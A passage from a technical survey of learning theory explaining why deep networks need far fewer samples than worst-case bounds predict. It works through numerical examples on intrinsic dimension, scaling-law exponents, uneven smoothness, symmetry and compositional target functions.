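n^(−2s(1−η)/(2s+√(log n/θ))) · (log n)^(3/2),

and it requires n to be large enough that log(log n)/√(θ log n) ≤ η. With θ = 1 and 1.2 million samples, η cannot be below 0.71. For s = 1 and all constants set to 1, the bound on the squared error is then about 12, although f never exceeds 1 in absolute value. The example also depends on how quickly the spread declines. If it declines as i^(−ω), p is of order n^((1+1/ω)/ω). For ω = 2 that is about 36,000 at 1.2 million samples, which is little better than the number of pixels.

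Nagler and Langer handle noise more simply. Suppose the data lie within δ of a p-dimensional set in every coordinate. Enlarging each cube slightly covers the noise without adding any cubes, so the number of cubes stays of order h^(−p) as long as h ≥ 3δ. For s = 1 and ε = 0.1, noise of up to about 0.03 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, therefore leaves this order unchanged. Noise becomes a problem only when the required accuracy calls for smaller cubes.

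Their paper also gives the sharpest rates so far for fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit of the previous layer. Most earlier theorems required very wide networks with most weights equal to zero. The new bound on the squared error is of order (log n/n)^(2s/(2s+p)). In ten dimensions with s = 1, the older bounds for fully connected networks contained a factor of at least (log n)^4 and rose until n passed ten billion, while the new one falls from n = 3 onwards. Tang (2025), in *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks*, had already reached the optimal exponent in a different framework, with a factor of (log n)^4, by constructing a narrower network.

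Part of the remaining logarithm arises because the network isn't told where the data lie. A grid with K cells along each axis has K^d cells, of which only about K^p are occupied, and the network has to store which cells these are as well as the values of f there. Nagler and Langer prove that the metric entropy of a family of functions suited to every p-dimensional set must be larger, by a factor of log(1/ε), than that of a family suited to one known set. They leave the constants in their theorems unspecified and remark that such constants typically grow exponentially with dimension.

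### Measuring the dimension of photographs

All of this helps only if p is small for real data. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated it from the distances between images. In p dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows as r^p, so the k-th nearest neighbour is about k^(1/p) times as far away as the first. For k = 20 that ratio is 4.5 in two dimensions but only 1.08 in forty. If T_j is the distance from an image to its j-th nearest neighbour, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the dimension is

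1 / (the average of log(T_k/T_j) over j = 1, …, k − 1).

Pope and colleagues averaged the reciprocals of these estimates over many images and inverted the result. The last column of the table gives the sample sizes obtained by putting their estimates into the sample-size formula, with all constants set to 1.

| Images | Estimated p, for k from 3 to 20 | n at s = 1, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 7 to 13 | 10^9 to 10^15 |
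| CelebA faces | 9 to 26 | 10^11 to 10^28 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 13 to 26 | 10^15 to 10^28 |
| ImageNet photographs | 26 to 43 | 10^28 to 10^45 |

To check the estimator, Pope and colleagues used a network trained to generate pictures of dogs from 128 random inputs. With all but ten inputs held at zero, the images have dimension at most ten, and the estimates were close to ten. But the estimates levelled off at about thirty. With k = 10, the estimate was 27 for 32 free inputs and 32 for both 64 and 128. The true dimension may be lower than the number of free inputs, but inputs 65 to 128 probably add something to it. When Pope and colleagues added 2,560-dimensional noise to CIFAR-10, the estimates were between 136 and 197. They attribute the shortfall to a lack of samples, which is another instance of the curse of dimensionality. The estimate of 43 for ImageNet could therefore be much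 too low.

One argument for the low dimension estimates is that the estimator measures dimension at roughly the distance between neighbouring samples, and a local learner with the same data cannot use anything finer. A direction in which the data vary too little to detect at that scale may not matter until there are more samples.

Other estimators disagree widely, though:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Reported by |
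|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour likelihood, k = 5 | 11 | 21 | Pope and colleagues |
| The same with a correction for curvature and uneven density | 25 | 96 | Pope and colleagues |
| Ratio of the two nearest distances | 15 | 11 | Pope and colleagues |
| Distances along a neighbour graph | 7 | 7 | Pope and colleagues |
| Local principal components | 37 | 9 | Nakada and Imaizumi |
| Expected simplex skewness | 29 | 28 | Nakada and Imaizumi |

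Two of these methods give clearly higher intrinsic dimensions for handwritten digits than for colour photographs, which is hard to believe. For CIFAR-10, the estimates range from 7 to 96, so the formula gives sample sizes from 10^9 to 10^98.

The evidence that the data's dimension affects learning is stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of that dimension. Pope and colleagues trained a network to tell apart pictures of two dog breeds, generated from 16, 32, 64 or 128 free inputs. With more free inputs, the network needed more training images to reach the same test error. Enlarging the images from 16 to 256 pixels on a side, with the number of free inputs fixed, made almost no difference, which confirms that pixel count is the wrong measure of dimension. Real image data sets with higher estimated dimension usually needed more examples too, but there were exceptions, and Pope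 and colleagues conclude that dimension is one influence among several.

### The sample size that remains

Replacing the dimension 50,176 with a number between 26 and 43 lowers the ImageNet sample estimate by about 50,000 orders of magnitude. Learning a Lipschitz function at ε = 0.1 would still take 10^28 to 10^45 samples, while ImageNet has 1.2 million photographs.

More smoothness would close the gap in theory. For 1.2 million samples, the exponent 2 + p/s must be 6.08, so s must be 6.4 if p = 26 and 10.5 if p = 43. These values are much smaller than the 12,300 required without the manifold, but a local polynomial could hardly make use of that much smoothness. A polynomial of degree 6 in 26 dimensions has 906,192 coefficients, so the whole data set would barely be enough to fit one. A polynomial of degree 10 in 43 dimensions has about 19 billion coefficients.

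A gentle slope may help more than extra derivatives. Suppose the photographs formed a flat cube of p dimensions and f had Euclidean slope at most 1. The earlier calculation with waves then shows that about 4 × 10^10 samples are enough for ε = 0.1 when p = 26, and 7 × 10^12 when p = 43. These upper bounds are many powers of ten below what the formula gives. They are still tens of thousands to millions of times the size of ImageNet, but close enough that a moderately favourable target could make up the difference.

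### Predicting exponents from dimension

If p controls the rate, it should be possible to measure p first and then predict the slope of a scaling curve. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, tried this for the number of parameters N, with enough data that overfitting played no role. A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function. If it divides a p-dimensional set into N pieces, each has width h ≈ N^(−1/p). A linear piece misses a function with bounded second derivatives by about h², and squaring gives

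loss of order h^4 = N^(−4/p).

The exponent is therefore about 4/p, or larger if the function has special structure. Without noise, the minimax formula gives the same exponent for the number of samples when s = 2, but Sharma and Kaplan derived and tested theirs for network size.

The prediction works well in controlled experiments. The researchers generated random functions with 2 to 19 inputs, trained networks of many sizes to imitate them, and estimated p from the activity in each trained network's last hidden layer. Four divided by the measured exponent was close to the estimated p throughout. They also tested the sum of a function of three inputs and a function of six others. The combined inputs have dimension nine, but the exponent depended only on the six-input function, as expected, since a network can learn the two functions separately.

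A small image classifier on CIFAR-10 also fitted the 4/p rule. For the language model GPT-2, the exponent of 0.076 implies a p of about 53, but the measured dimension was above 90. This is compatible with 4/p as a lower limit on the exponent, though a limit of 0.044 is too far below 0.076 to predict it closely. Their tests also showed that the estimator usually underestimates the dimension when it is above about 20, so the true discrepancy may be larger.

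Sharma and Kaplan stress that p depends on the task as well as the data, since a classifier can discard whatever does not affect the label. This is reasonable, but it weakens the explanation. A network that has learned to separate dogs from cats has already compressed the photographs, so the low dimension of its last layer may result from successful learning rather than cause it. The dimension of the photographs themselves predicts the data exponent less well. With p between 26 and 43, the predicted exponent 4/p is 0.09 to 0.15, whereas Hestness and colleagues measured 0.309 on ImageNet.

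*Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (Havrilla and Liao, 2024) extended the manifold theorems to transformers, the architecture behind language models. For s up to 1 and exact outputs, its bound on the squared error is of order d·p²·n^(−2s/(2s+p)), apart from logarithms. The number of layers hardly grows, but the number of attention heads (units that combine information from different positions) is of order p·n^(p/(2s+p)). For p = 16, s = 1 and a billion samples, that is more than a billion heads, whereas the models in the paper's experiments had 12 per layer.

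Those experiments tested the exponent 2/(2+p), which assumes s = 1. Havrilla and Liao trained models with 125 million parameters on web text, database code and simple stories, and estimated p from the last layer with the nearest-neighbour method. On web text p was about 16, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.11. The predicted and measured exponents agreed to within 0.02 on all three data sets. The stories had the lowest dimension and the steepest curve.

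This agreement is weaker than it looks. All three measured exponents were between 0.1 and 0.15, so a constant guess of 0.125 would have been within 0.025 of each. The estimate of p ranged from about 13 to 20 depending on model size and position in the text, which moves the predicted exponent from 0.13 to 0.09. The fits had no term for irreducible loss, and adding one roughly tripled the exponent in other experiments. For network size, the theory predicts an exponent of 2/p, or 0.13 on web text, but the measured exponent for GPT-2 is 0.076.

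Another difficulty is that the two studies found very different dimensions for text. Sharma and Kaplan got more than 90 from a model with 117 million parameters, using the last token of each passage. Within a single passage, they found only about 7. Havrilla and Liao got about 16 from a model of nearly the same size, using 32 random tokens per document. These numbers describe different samples of model activity, and the theory does not determine which one should go into the formula.

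One test avoids measuring p altogether. If the exponent for network size is a = 2s/p and the exponent for data is b = 2s/(2s+p), then

b = a/(1 + a),

whatever p and s are. Havrilla and Liao apply this to published curves. For Hoffmann and colleagues' models, a = 0.34 predicts b = 0.25, and the published value was 0.28. For GPT-2, a = 0.076 predicts 0.070, against 0.095. The theory requires the data exponent to be the smaller of the two, and for GPT-2 it is the larger.

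### Uneven dimension and the role of the labels

A single dimension p may be the wrong description of the data. In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) examined the vectors that four language models use to represent the tokens in their vocabularies. For each token, they counted the other tokens within a distance r. The slope of this count against r on logarithmic axes is the local dimension, which stays constant over small distances on a gently curved manifold. A statistically significant change in the slope is therefore evidence against a manifold.

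They found such changes at only 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and at only 33 to 54 tokens in each of the other three models, and sharp bends in a manifold could produce the same result. More strikingly, the median dimension in GPT-2 was 389 at small distances and 14 at larger ones, and a quarter of the tokens had a dimension of 20 or less at small distances.

This is a problem for theorems that assume a smooth manifold of constant dimension, such as Havrilla and Liao's, although they took their estimates from the last layer rather than from these input vectors. It is less of a problem for the Minkowski theorems, which need only a count of cubes and hold for sets with corners and pinched places. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the dimension is even expected to change with scale. But if it does, one measured number is not enough to predict a learning curve over a wide range of n.

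A more basic limitation is that p depends only on the distances between inputs. It doesn't reflect the labels or which pixels are next to each other, even though Kadkhodaie and colleagues' denoiser did worse on faces with rearranged pixels.

Shuffling ImageNet's labels at random among its photographs would leave p unchanged, but the training labels would then carry no information about new photographs beyond how common each category is. In regression terms, the shuffled labels are pure noise around a constant function. Coin-toss labels, as in the earlier example with the corners of the cube, do define a target function, but learning it takes far too many examples. With p = 26 there are about 10^26 cells of side 0.1, so if each cell had its own coin toss and the photographs were spread evenly, 1.2 million examples would give the labels of almost none of the cells. Networks learned the real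 labels from that many examples, so if p is anywhere near 26, the labels in different regions must be related in some way that a low dimension and a bounded slope do not capture.

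## Explaining the gap by uneven smoothness and symmetry, 2018 to 2026

The proof of Stone's lower bound divides the input space into cells and independently chooses the sign of a bump in each one. Low-dimensional data reduce the number of cells but leave the signs independent. An assumption about the target function can make the signs depend on one another, wherever the data lie. For example, the function may hardly change in most directions, or its value may stay the same under a transformation such as shifting a photograph.

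### Smoothness that differs by direction

Suppose f has smoothness s₁ in the first coordinate, s₂ in the second, and so on. A bump of height δ then needs a width of about δ^(1/s_i) in coordinate i, so it can be narrow in rough directions but must be wide in smooth ones. Its cell has volume

δ^(1/s₁) · … · δ^(1/s_d) = δ^(1/s̃), where 1/s̃ = 1/s₁ + … + 1/s_d.

About n·δ^(1/s̃) samples fall into the cell, and each gives evidence in proportion to δ². The sign stays unreadable as long as n·δ^(2+1/s̃) is below a constant, which gives

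squared error of order n^(−2s̃/(2s̃+1)), and n ≥ ε^(−(2+1/s̃)).

If every s_i equals s, then s̃ = s/d, and the exponent is (2s/d)/(2s/d + 1) = 2s/(2s+d), as in Stone's theorem. In general, each coordinate adds 1/s_i to the exponent of the sample size, so a very smooth coordinate adds almost nothing.

If s_i = i², the function is Lipschitz in the first coordinate and has smoothness 4 in the second and 100 in the tenth. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is at most π²/6 ≈ 1.645, so its reciprocal s̃ is at least 0.61, and the squared error falls with an exponent of at least 0.55, however many coordinates there are. With constants set to 1, reaching ε = 0.1 takes about 4,400 samples.

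In *Deep learning is adaptive to intrinsic dimensionality of model smoothness*, Suzuki and Nitanda (2019) proved that the best-fitting ReLU network reaches this rate up to a factor of (log n)³, and that no estimator has a better exponent. Their result requires most of the network's weights to be zero, and nobody knows in advance which ones should be nonzero. Yang and Fan (2026) removed this requirement in *Approximation and learning of anisotropic and mixed smooth functions*, reaching the same exponent with fully connected networks.

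They also warn that the constant in their approximation bound may still grow exponentially with d. One reason is that a function can be very smooth in a coordinate and still depend on it strongly. The product x₂x₅x₉ is linear in each of its coordinates, so the higher-order differences that Yang and Fan use to measure smoothness are all zero. There are 2^d such products of distinct coordinates. If every s_i is at least 1 and sizes are root mean squares, the class contains every combination of these products with size at most 1. By the argument used earlier for Krieg and Ullrich's class, a random target of this kind leaves an expected squared error of at least 1 − n/2^d. In 100 dimensions that is practically 1 for any sample anyone could collect, although the formula gives 4,400. (Yang and Fan's regression theorem also caps |f|, which excludes many of these combinations, so the problem may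 be less severe there.)

### Mixed smoothness

Suzuki had earlier studied mixed smoothness in *Adaptivity of deep ReLU network for learning* (2018). This condition treats all coordinates alike but bounds more derivatives than ordinary smoothness does. For two inputs and smoothness 2, the ordinary class bounds the five derivatives of total order one or two. Mixed smoothness bounds three more, the highest of which is taken twice in x₁ and twice in x₂.

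When f is written as a sum of waves, this limits each wave's amplitude according to the product of its frequencies instead of the largest frequency. Of the 10,000 pairs of whole frequencies from 1 to 100, only 482 have a product of at most 100. In d dimensions, the number of waves whose frequencies have a product of at most K is of order K·(log K)^(d−1), compared with K^d when each frequency is at most K. The squared error therefore falls at the one-input rate, n^(−2s/(2s+1)), times a power of log n whose exponent grows with d.

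For one version of the class with s = 1 and d = 100, the minimax lower bound that Yang and Fan quote from Suzuki contains (log n)^99. The product (log n)^99 · n^(−2/3) rises until n reaches about 10^64, so the asymptotic formula is useless at realistic sample sizes.

Counting waves at a fixed accuracy gives a much better result. The class for which Krieg and Ullrich found that random sampling removes the curse is a mixed-smoothness class with s = 1. In terms of the cosine waves used earlier, its functions satisfy

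Σ (1 + π²k₁²) · … · (1 + π²k_d²) · a_k² ≤ 1.

An estimator can drop every wave for which the product in front of a_k² exceeds 100, because together these waves contribute at most 0.01 to the squared error. A wave that varies in two or more coordinates has a product of at least (1 + π²)² ≈ 118, so only the constant and three waves per coordinate remain, or 301 waves for d = 100. If |f| ≤ 1 and the noise has standard deviation 1, about 60,000 samples keep the root-mean-square error below 0.15. For a photograph with 50,176 pixels, 30 million samples are enough to achieve the same accuracy.

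This class avoids the curse of dimensionality by being very restrictive. Every remaining wave varies in a single coordinate, so every function in the class is within 0.1 of an additive function. We wouldn't expect to recognise a dog by adding up separate functions of single pixels. A limit above 1 would allow interactions between coordinates, but it would also leave more waves.

Mixed smoothness also depends on the choice of axes. The function |x₁ − ½| qualifies with s = 1, but |x₁ − x₂| does not, because its mixed derivative is infinite along its diagonal kink. Suzuki and Nitanda wanted a condition that could also hold along other directions, and they considered the logarithmic factor too large to ignore.

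### Inputs with infinitely many coordinates

Okumoto and Suzuki, in *Learnability of convolutional neural networks for infinite dimensional input*, avoided dependence on dimension by limiting how much f can vary in its later coordinates. In their class of unevenly smooth functions, f is a sum of waves, each with weight 2^M, where M is the largest a_i·m_i over all coordinates i. Here a_i acts as the smoothness in coordinate i. The level m_i is 0 if the wave does not vary in coordinate i, 1 for frequency 1, 2 for frequencies 2 and 3, 3 for frequencies 4 to 7, and so on. In the simplest version, the sum of (weight × amplitude)² over all waves must be at most 1.

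With a_i = i², a wave that varies in the second coordinate has a weight of at least 2⁴ = 16, and one that varies in the third has a weight of at least 2⁹ = 512. Dropping all waves with weights above 10 adds a root-mean-square error of at most 0.1 and leaves 15 waves: the constant, and the sines and cosines of frequency 1 to 7 in the first coordinate. With uniform inputs and the same limits on f and the noise as before, 3,000 samples keep the total error below 0.15, even with infinitely many coordinates. The assumption is strong, because it implies that f is within 0.1 of a function of the first coordinate alone.

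### Finding the directions that matter

The last calculation also assumed that the relevant coordinate was known in advance. A fixed basis requires this information, whereas a network has to learn it from the data.

Suppose the important coordinate could be any of 50,176 pixels. A fixed basis then needs 14 waves for each pixel, or about 700,000 in all, and the same calculation gives 140 million samples instead of 3,000. But identifying the right pixel takes only log 50,176 ≈ 10.8 nats of information, which by the entropy equation adds only about 1,100 samples at ε = 0.1. The smoothness of f does not explain this difference.

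In *Minimax Optimality of Convolutional Neural Networks for Infinite Dimensional Input-Output Problems*, Nishimura and Suzuki (2024) proved a version of this for inputs and outputs that both have infinitely many coordinates. They compared networks with linear estimators, such as kernel ridge regression and nearest neighbours, which predict a weighted sum of the training outputs using weights that depend only on the inputs. A linear estimator has the same worst-case error on a class of functions as on the larger class containing all their averages. If different functions have different important coordinates, their averages can depend on all those coordinates, which makes the larger class much harder to learn. The networks converge faster than linear estimators when the class allows the important coordinates to be scattered widely enough and the later output coordinates are small enough.

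Such a network can search a long input without becoming very deep. In one construction, every filter reads three positions, and the spacing between them triples with each layer. Ten layers therefore cover 3^10 = 59,049 positions, more than the number of pixels in a 224 × 224 image.

Suzuki and Nitanda let f be unevenly smooth along unknown directions, which includes functions of a few linear combinations of the inputs. For a single relevant direction with smoothness s > 1, measured on average over the cube, they showed that the squared error of linear estimators falls no faster than about

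n^(−(2s+d)/(2s+2d)),

while the best-fitting network has n^(−2s/(2s+1)), up to logarithms. At s = 2 and d = 100, the exponents are 0.51 and 0.8. This is a real advantage for the network, but the bound for linear estimators approaches n^(−1/2) as d grows. It therefore does not show that kernel methods need exponentially many samples here.

The important coordinates can differ between inputs. In photographs, the object to be labelled may appear anywhere, and the label depends more on it than on the background. Takakura and Suzuki (2023), in *Approximation and Estimation Ability of Transformers for Sequence-to-Sequence Functions*, studied this case for functions that map one sequence to another and whose output shifts by the same amount as the input. A transformer can select different positions for each input because its attention weights depend on the input. Takakura and Suzuki found nearly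 the same rate as when the important positions are fixed.

All these results are about the network that fits the data best, and none of them shows that training finds it.

### Exact symmetry

A function that is constant along some direction is infinitely smooth in that direction, so the direction adds nothing to 1/s̃. Suzuki and Nitanda had such cases in mind. For example, shifting a photograph should not change its label.

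The effect of a symmetry can be read off the bump argument. If a mirror image always has the same label as the original, the bumps in a cell and in its mirror image must have the same sign, and the samples in both cells help to determine it. With G such transformations, a cell has G copies, which together contain G·n·h^d samples. The rest of the argument is unchanged, so

squared error of order (G·n)^(−2s/(2s+d)).

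G symmetries therefore have the same effect as G times as many samples.

A continuous group of transformations can also lower the effective dimension. Rotating a cell of width h through all angles sweeps out a ring of about 1/h cells. If it takes g numbers to specify a transformation, the group has dimension g, and a cell usually has on the order of h^(−g) copies. Together, these copies contain about n·h^(d−g) samples, so d − g replaces d.

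Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, proved both effects for kernel ridge regression with inputs on a closed manifold. They also proved a matching lower bound that holds for every estimator. In their proof, they count the waves that a symmetry leaves unchanged. On a circle with one mirror symmetry, about half of the sines and cosines are unchanged. For G symmetries, the unchanged share approaches 1/G at high frequencies.

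The dimension can drop by less than g. Rotations of an ordinary sphere form a three-dimensional group, but the sphere has only two dimensions. Each point stays fixed under rotations about the axis through it, and the dimension of this set, which is one, has to be subtracted from the group's three. The effective dimension is then 2 − (3 − 1) = 0, as expected, because a function unchanged by every rotation must be constant.

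Shift symmetry saves little data for photographs. If pixels that leave one side re-enter on the other, a 224 × 224 photograph has 50,176 possible shifts. By Tahmasebi and Jegelka's result, each photograph then counts as much as 50,176 photographs (about 10^4.7) would without the symmetry. This lowers the formula's sample size from 10^50178 to about 10^50173.

Combining symmetry with low-dimensional data lowers the estimated number of samples needed, but it remains far above the roughly 10^6 photographs in ImageNet. Shifting an image in two directions, rotating it and resizing it form a four-dimensional family of transformations. If the photographs have an intrinsic dimension between 26 and 43, exact invariance to all these transformations would lower the estimate for s = 1 and ε = 0.1 by a factor of 10^4, from 10^28–10^45 to 10^24–10^41.

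Symmetry matters far more for data without a natural order. A cloud of 1,000 points in space has 3,000 coordinates, for which the formula gives 10^3002 samples. Ignoring the order of the points divides this number by 1,000! ≈ 10^2568, and ignoring the cloud's overall position and orientation removes six dimensions, or another factor of 10^6. That leaves about 10^428 samples, which is still far too many to collect, although symmetry has removed most of the exponent.

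However, the gain cannot be a factor of G at every sample size. If a label did not depend on the order of the 50,176 pixels, G would be about 10^214064, and the formula would give far less than one sample. Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, explain why the full gain appears only when n is large. A learner with little data estimates only low frequencies, where much more than 1/G of the waves may be invariant (the constant always is).

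Bietti and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 12 coordinates and 5,000 training samples. Rotating the entries within six blocks of two gives 2^6 = 64 symmetries, and rotating them within two blocks of six gives 6^2 = 36. The gain from the larger group appeared later, as their theory predicted. For Lipschitz targets, the exponent remains of order 1/d for a finite group of any size.

### Small deformations

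A slightly stretched handwritten 7 is still a 7. There are many more small deformations like this than there are shifts, but they do not form a group, because many in a row can turn a 7 into a 1. Invariance to them can therefore only be approximate.

Bietti and colleagues model this with rearrangements of d positions on a ring. A rearrangement σ is allowed if

|σ(u) − σ(v) − (u − v)| ≤ 2·|u − v| for all positions u and v,

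with differences measured around the ring. There are at least 1.714^d of these, so their number grows exponentially with d, whereas the number of shifts is only d. The target is a function smoothed by averaging over all allowed rearrangements, and the sample savings can also be exponential in d.

Even an exponential reduction in sample size may be too small. Under this condition, the difference between the new positions of two neighbours can take at most four values, so there are fewer than d·4^d allowed rearrangements. For d = 50,176, this bound is about 10^30214. In the theorem by Bietti and colleagues, the sample size cannot fall by a factor larger than the number of rearrangements, so at least 10^19964 of the original 10^50178 samples would still be needed. They conclude that the rates for rough targets are still "generically cursed by dimension". Their rearrangements also shuffle nearby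 pixels instead of stretching the picture, so the model captures the number of small deformations better than their appearance.

### Evidence from images and sound

The case that real tasks have uneven smoothness rests mostly on plausible examples. Suzuki suggests in *高次元データ学習における特徴学習の優位性* that image labels depend more on coarse structure than on fine detail. Nishimura and Suzuki point out that audio tasks are often sensitive to particular frequency bands. Neither work measures the smoothness of a real target in different directions.

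Pope and colleagues' experiment with enlarged pictures of dogs is consistent with the idea, since extra pixels should require almost no extra training data if the label does not depend on the added coordinates. But low-dimensional data explain the result equally well.

Learning curves cannot distinguish between the explanations either. Under uneven smoothness, the d/s of about 4.5 calculated from ImageNet's curve becomes 1/s̃ ≈ 4.5. The function could be Lipschitz in four directions, have smoothness 2 in a fifth, and be nearly flat in tens of thousands of others. The same value is equally consistent with a Lipschitz function on data of dimension 4.5.

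Bietti and colleagues cite *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets* (2021), by Petrini, Favero, Geiger and Wyart, for the finding that a trained network's response to small smooth deformations is a strong indicator of its performance. This is some evidence that image labels tolerate deformation, but it doesn't measure how many training images that tolerance saves. *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations* (2017) gives a reason to expect some saving. In the convolutional models it studies, separating two images that differ by a slight deformation by a clear margin requires a function with a large norm, and the guarantees for new images get worse as the norm grows.

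Kadkhodaie and colleagues' denoiser performs worse on scrambled faces, which is harder to explain by uneven smoothness alone. Scrambling every face in the same way only renames the coordinates, so a function that is smooth in most directions remains so. But it destroys the shift symmetry, because shifting a scrambled face one pixel to the right does not give the scrambled version of the shifted face. It also separates neighbouring pixels, which alone would hurt a denoiser that estimates each pixel from a small patch around it.

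## Explaining the gap by composition of simple functions, 2016 to 2026

To recognise a face, a program might find edges in the photograph, combine nearby edges into eyes and mouths, and combine those into a face. Each step uses only a few results from the previous step. A target function of this form is compositional, meaning that it nests simpler functions that each take few inputs. Such a function can depend on every pixel, and the photographs may fill the whole input cube.

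In the bump argument, composition links the signs of bumps in distant cells. Suppose x₁ and x₂ affect f only through a single number g(x₁, x₂). A bump in g then appears in cells throughout the cube that share the same x₁ and x₂. About n·h² samples help determine its sign, compared with n·h^d for a bump confined to one cell.

### The rate for nested functions

Schmidt-Hieber writes the target as

f = g_q ∘ … ∘ g₁ ∘ g₀,

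where each layer g_i takes the outputs of the previous layer as its inputs. A layer consists of component functions. The components in layer i have smoothness s_i, and each depends on at most t_i of the layer's inputs. For example, the function f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = g(a(x₁, x₃), b(x₁, x₂)) has three inputs, but t = 2 in both layers.

Up to logarithms, the best attainable squared error is the largest of the terms

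n^(−2s_i*/(2s_i*+t_i)), with s_i* = s_i · min(s_{i+1}, 1) · … · min(s_q, 1).

Each term is Stone's rate for one layer, with t_i in place of d, and the slowest layer sets the rate for the whole function. The factors in s_i* account for rough functions in later layers. For example, the square root has smoothness ½ and turns an error of 0.01 near zero into 0.1. If it acts on the output of a Lipschitz function, s* for the Lipschitz function is ½ instead of 1. Outer functions that are Lipschitz or smoother leave s_i unchanged.

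A component can also have many inputs without slowing the rate if it is very smooth. For example, a sum of a hundred numbers has t = 100, but it has derivatives of every order. Additive models are therefore a special case of these compositions.

The upper bound holds for a ReLU network with order log n layers, a limited number of nonzero weights, and a training error close to the lowest possible. This bound exceeds the rate above by a factor of order (log n)³. For the lower bound, Schmidt-Hieber puts the bumps into the slowest layer of the composition and chooses the other layers to pass them on. No estimator achieves a better exponent, provided that each component takes no more inputs than every earlier layer does.

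Michael Kohler and Adam Krzyżak (2017) had already proved fast rates for networks under a composition assumption, and Benedikt Bauer and Kohler (2019) extended them to smoother components. The 2019 theorem required the network's units to be at least as smooth as the target, which ruled out ReLUs.

### A tree with 65,536 inputs

A picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 = 2^16 brightness values. Suppose that f combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on for 16 levels, until one number is left. If all 65,535 components are Lipschitz, then s* = 1 and t = 2 in every layer, and

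squared error is of order n^(−2/(2+2)) = n^(−1/2).

With constants and logarithms ignored, ε = 0.1 takes 10^4 samples. For an arbitrary Lipschitz function of 65,536 inputs, Stone's formula gives 10^65538.

The figure of 10^4 samples is too low, because it does not depend on the number of components. The entropy equation gives a rough correction. Suppose that changing both inputs of a component by at most δ changes its output by at most δ, as when the component averages them. The errors of the 16 levels then add up at worst, so each component needs accuracy ε/16. A Lipschitz function of two variables has entropy of order (16/ε)² at that accuracy, so the 65,535 components have a total entropy of about 1.7 × 10^9 at ε = 0.1. Setting this equal to nε² gives about 1.7 × 10^11 samples.

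If each component can double the errors in its inputs, an error at the bottom level can grow by a factor of 2^15 by the top level. But if all components in a level are the same function, there are only 16 functions to learn. Convolutional networks build in this kind of assumption by applying the same weights at every position in an image.

| Assumption about the target, for d = 65,536 | Samples at ε = 0.1 |
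|---|---|
| Tree, constants and number of components ignored | 10^4 |
| Tree, errors add up, one function per level | 4 × 10^7 |
| Tree, errors add up, all components different | 1.7 × 10^11 |
| Tree, errors double at each level, all components different | 3 × 10^18 |
| Any Lipschitz function, constants ignored | 10^65538 |

If each level can multiply errors by K, the constant in the bound can grow like K^depth. In a balanced tree the depth is log₂ d, so this factor is only a power of d. In a chain of 1,000 levels with K = 2, the factor would be about 10^301, and the bound would be useless even though every component had few inputs.

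The logarithms matter too. With natural logarithms and all other constants set to 1, (log n)³ · n^(−1/2) falls to 0.01 only at about 7 × 10^12 samples. Schmidt-Hieber thinks a factor of (log n)² is probably an artefact of the proof. He also suggests that large constants may explain why deep learning beats other methods only on large data sets.

Nagler and Langer combine composition with low intrinsic dimension. If a component has ten inputs that always lie near a two-dimensional set, its rate depends on two dimensions instead of ten. They apply this to every layer, since researchers have found that the activity inside trained networks concentrates near low-dimensional sets. The theorem has to allow for inputs that lie near such a set but not exactly on it, because the network's approximation errors in lower layers push their outputs slightly off it.

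### Approximating the pieces and counting weights

The proof of the upper bound builds a small network for each component and stacks these networks in the same order as the components. A component with t inputs has a domain that the proof cuts into N cells, with a Taylor polynomial in each. Polynomials require multiplication, which ReLU units cannot do exactly. They can do it approximately with the help of the tent function T, which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the unit interval and falls back to 0 on the second. Write T_k for T applied k times in a row. Then for x between 0 and 1,

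x² = x − T₁(x)/4 − T₂(x)/16 − T₃(x)/64 − …

Stopping after ten terms leaves an error below one millionth. Each further term requires a few more units in one more layer, so the network's depth grows with log n. The network can also compute products from squares, since 2xy = (x+y)² − x² − y².

The network for one component has an error of order N^(−s/t). To follow that error upwards, Schmidt-Hieber uses the inequality

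error after layer i ≤ δ_i + Q · (error after layer i−1)^min(s_i, 1),

where δ_i is the new error made in layer i and Q is the Hölder constant of the true function there. By the time the error reaches the top, it is of order N^(−s*/t).

Estimating the weights adds a squared error of about the number of nonzero weights divided by n, or N/n up to logarithms. Setting N^(−2s*/t) equal to N/n gives

N = n^(t/(2s*+t)), and a squared error of order n^(−2s*/(2s*+t)).

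The constants in this construction are very large, and Schmidt-Hieber did not try to reduce them. For a Lipschitz component with two inputs and n = 10,000, the theorem allows nearly three million nonzero weights per cell.

### What shallow and fixed methods lose

A method that cannot nest functions may gain nothing from a compositional target. Schmidt-Hieber proves this for wavelet estimators, which approximate f by a sum of fixed, localized waves. The target is f(x) = h(x₁ + … + x_d), where h is an unknown function of one variable with smoothness s ≤ 1. Up to logarithms, the squared error of the best-fitting network falls as n^(−2s/(2s+1)), but that of a wavelet estimator can fall no faster than n^(−2s/(2s+d)). For s = 1 and d = 100, the exponents are −0.67 and −0.02. If h is a fine zigzag, f has equally large coefficients on waves all over the cube, and the estimator must determine each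 separately.

One hidden layer is enough for that target because it is a ridge function. Other functions need more layers to keep the number of units small. The zigzag function T_k has 2^k straight pieces. A deep network can compute it with k layers of two ReLU units, where each layer applies T(y) = 2·max(y, 0) − 4·max(y − ½, 0) on the unit interval. A network with one hidden layer of N units has at most N kinks, so at most N + 1 pieces. For k = 20, the deep network uses 40 units and the shallow one needs at least 1,048,575.

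These results are known as depth separation. They explain why depth can help, but they don't show whether it helps with photographs, because the labels are unlikely to depend on the pixels through a function with a million zigzags. They also measure the number of units a network needs instead of the number of samples, and they don't establish whether training finds the small deep network.

### The Random Hierarchy Model

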